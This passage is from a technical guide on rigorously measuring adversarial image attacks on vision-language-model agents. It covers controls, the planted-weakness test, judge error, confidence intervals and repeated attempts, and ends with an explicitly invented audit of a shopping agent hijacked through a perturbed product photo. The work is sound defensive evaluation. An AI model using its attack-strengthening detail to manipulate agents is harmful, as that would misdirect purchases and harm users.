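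Clean photos show how often the agent makes the attacker's preferred mistake without any attack, and random noise shows how much of the remaining effect comes from ordinary damage. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, which is practical for an encoder but not for an agent. *SIR*, a paper on automated attacks against computer-use agents, lists costs of $25 to $250 per 50 runs, depending on the model. At those prices, 10,000 runs on a single photo would cost $5,000 to $50,000. A tester can run the large noise test on the encoder and give the agent a few noisy versions of each photo. For a patch, a useful extra control is the one Liu and colleagues used in AgentHijack. They replaced the optimised patch with a harmless piece of an ordinary web page, which did not trigger the attacker's command.

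All these checks look for signs of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Their test works on one clean image at a time:

1. Keep the network as it is, except for its last layer.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, well inside the budget, and at least one copy at its edge.
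3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

The edge copies are built to be adversarial, so a competent attack should find one. The tester also tries a similar number of random changes, to check that the edge copies aren't too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and the attacks used in 11 of them failed. They broke two of those 11 defences themselves, and other researchers had already broken the other nine.

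To use this on a VLM, a tester could freeze the vision encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings. This would reveal a fault in the image processing or the encoder's gradients, but it wouldn't check the part of an attack that runs through the language model.

If the agent has a defence, the tester has to attack the defence too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) first examines each defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail. It then constructs a loss that gradient descent can reduce, runs the attack, and uses the results to revise the attack. For defences that include a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues add a test in which the attack must deliberately trigger the detector. If it can't, the attack probably doesn't take the detector into account.

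### Logs, judges and human checks

A tester can score most agent attacks from records of the run, without a judge model. Zhang and colleagues used page addresses, the agent's actions and the website's logs to determine whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it interacted with that page, and whether it completed the harmful action. The tester still has to define each outcome. Zhang and colleagues counted a sign-in as complete when the agent entered any text on the fake page, so a made-up password would count as much as a real one.

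Descriptions of images usually do need a judge. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the judge's decision and true success are different things, and a comparison of attack rates has to assume something about how they relate. The size of the problem depends on the rate. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of real successes and also accepts 5% of failures. If it reports a 10% success rate, the true rate is

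(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 5.6%

Nearly half of the recorded successes are mistakes. With the same judge, the measured success rate would be 59% if the true rate were 60%, so a judge that is good enough for testing a vulnerable model may be useless for testing a robust one.

To measure these errors, people should label a random sample of the judge's acceptances and another of its rejections, without knowing its decisions or which outputs came from attacks. Checking only the acceptances would miss every successful attack that the judge rejected. The judge should receive only text, since the altered image may mislead it too.

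Using one of the tested models as the judge, as M-Attack-V2 did, adds a further doubt. M-Attack-V2 did check another part of its scoring, the keywords. GPT-6 Astra wrote keywords for 100 target pictures that already had keywords from people, and the two sets led to the same decision in 87% to 93% of cases. The overall rates differed by up to nine points, which could matter if the developer's pass mark is close to the result.

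### How many cases to run

If no attack succeeds in 100 cases, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. In general, if no attack succeeds in n cases, the true rate could still be roughly 3/n.

For other results, *SIR* and *Learning to Inject*, a paper on automated text attacks, both use the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

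Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two simple attacks never succeeded in 144 cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the upper end of the interval was still 2.6%. The costs in the table are based on the prices per run in *SIR* (2026) and exclude the cost of computing the images.

| Cases | Highest plausible rate after zero successes | 95% interval after a 10% result | Cost of one run per case |
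|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4% to 21% | $25 to $250 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6% to 17% | $50 to $500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7% to 14% | $150 to $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8% to 12% | $500 to $5,000 |

For 60 successes in 100 cases, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. The gap between M-Attack-V2's 60% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance, if the samples were independent. The gap between its 76% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna is less likely to be chance, which would produce a gap that large between independent samples of 100 less than 1% of the time.

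Testing both versions on the same photos allows a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test counts only the photos whose result changed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 photos before an update and 68 after. If eight photos changed from failure to success and none changed back, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 14 changed to success and six changed back, the same rise would be weak evidence of a real difference. Developers who compare versions should publish the number of changes in each direction.

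These calculations assume independent cases. Fifty photos with ten user requests each give 500 runs, but runs that share a photo may be correlated. If the correlation between two such runs is 0.5, the 500 runs carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts weaken the Wilson interval, and that no formula can make up for unrepresentative cases. One way to account for this correlation is to draw whole photos at random, with all their runs, recalculate the rate, and repeat this about 1,000 times to see how much the rate varies. Using more photos and fewer runs of each is usually better.

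A larger sample can't make up for a weak attack either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails for one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker might find it directly. Sample size determines how well the result applies to other photos and tasks, but finding the worst change to each photo requires a good search.

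### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt rises to 98% over 392 attempts, the number used in one published jailbreak method.

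The formula fails when some cases are much easier than others, as in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of single attempts. If every photo has the same 10% chance, ten attempts per photo will produce at least one success on 65% of photos. If the attack always works on one photo in ten and never works on the others, ten attempts per photo will still succeed on only 10%. A tester has to repeat individual cases to tell these situations apart.

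*Cortex* uses an estimate that doesn't assume equally difficult cases. For a case with n recorded attempts and c successes, it takes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record include a success. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 78%. The tester then averages the estimates over all cases.

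Testers also need to define an attempt. An advertiser who revises a pop-up ten times before showing it to a user has made one attempt with ten queries, and *Cortex* counts adaptive attacks this way. Counting each revision separately would make the success rate per attempt look much lower than it is.

### An illustrative audit of a shopping agent

All the results in this example are invented. A developer plans to release an agent that uses a closed VLM to buy household goods. The threat is the seller from the first row of the table, who controls one product photo and wants the agent to order a $400 coffee machine when the user asked for the cheapest one.

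The developer prepares 300 tasks, each with a different photo and a page of ten listings. A confused agent would pick the seller's product by chance only about one time in ten, compared with one in two in Qian and Kang's shop. Following Wu and colleagues, the developer keeps only tasks that the agent completed without an attack, and starts each run on a page where the photo is in view. The developer passes the photos through a private copy of the shop's software as ordinary files.

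Before the test, the developer writes down the pass rule. The developer must be 95% confident that a seller with white-box access and a budget of 8/255 gets an order within five runs on fewer than 5% of tasks. In a test of 300 tasks, this means the seller can succeed on at most eight. The rule includes a margin of safety but still passes most good agents, since an agent with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time.

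| Photo | Seller's listing clicked, first run | Ordered, first run | Ordered in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Random noise | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Visible "best deal" label | 41 | 13 | 22 |
| Computed on open surrogates | 52 | 17 | 29 |
| White-box, original settings | 19 | 5 | 7 |
| White-box, after repairs | 165 | 57 | 76 |

The original white-box attack produces orders on seven tasks, which would meet the rule. But the transferred photos work on 29, and an attacker with the weights should do at least as well. The developer runs the planted-weakness test on the encoder. The attack fails it, and the developer traces the fault to a rounding step in the image processing that blocks the gradient. After the developer substitutes an approximate gradient and adds steps and restarts until the results level off, the attack succeeds on 76 tasks, or 25%, so the agent fails the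 rule by a wide margin.

The developer adds a price check that compares the order with the shop's checkout data and asks the user about any mismatch. The second test uses 300 new tasks, because the first set influenced the design, and the developer recomputes every photo against the new system. In the first run of each task, the agent still clicks the seller's listing on 158 tasks but orders the machine on only three. Within five runs, it orders the machine on seven tasks. If every run independently had a 1% chance of ending in that order, the expected number would be about 15, so a few tasks are probably much more vulnerable than the rest. The developer finds that most of them involve bundles, for which the check compared the wrong prices.

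Seven orders meet the rule, with an upper limit of 4.3% at 95% confidence. At 16/255, the seller gets orders on 12 tasks, which would have failed the rule. Without an attack, the check also lowers the number of ordinary tasks completed from 273 to 264 out of 300. The two tests, with seven conditions at 8/255 and five runs per task, take 10,500 agent runs. At the prices in *SIR*, these would cost about $5,000 to $53,000.

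The published report could then read as follows:

> We tested attacks by a seller who has the model's weights and can alter one product photo by up to 8/255. The agent ordered the seller's product within five runs on 7 of 300 tasks. The 95% upper confidence bound was 4.3%, below the 5% threshold we set before testing. At 16/255, the agent ordered it on 12 tasks, which put the upper bound above the threshold. The agent clicked the seller's listing in 53% of first runs, so protection depends mainly on the price check. This check reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 91% to 88%. We recomputed all the altered photos for the final system and confirmed that more steps and restarts did not raise the attack's success rate. We did not test adverts, documents, or shops whose checkout data the agent cannot read.
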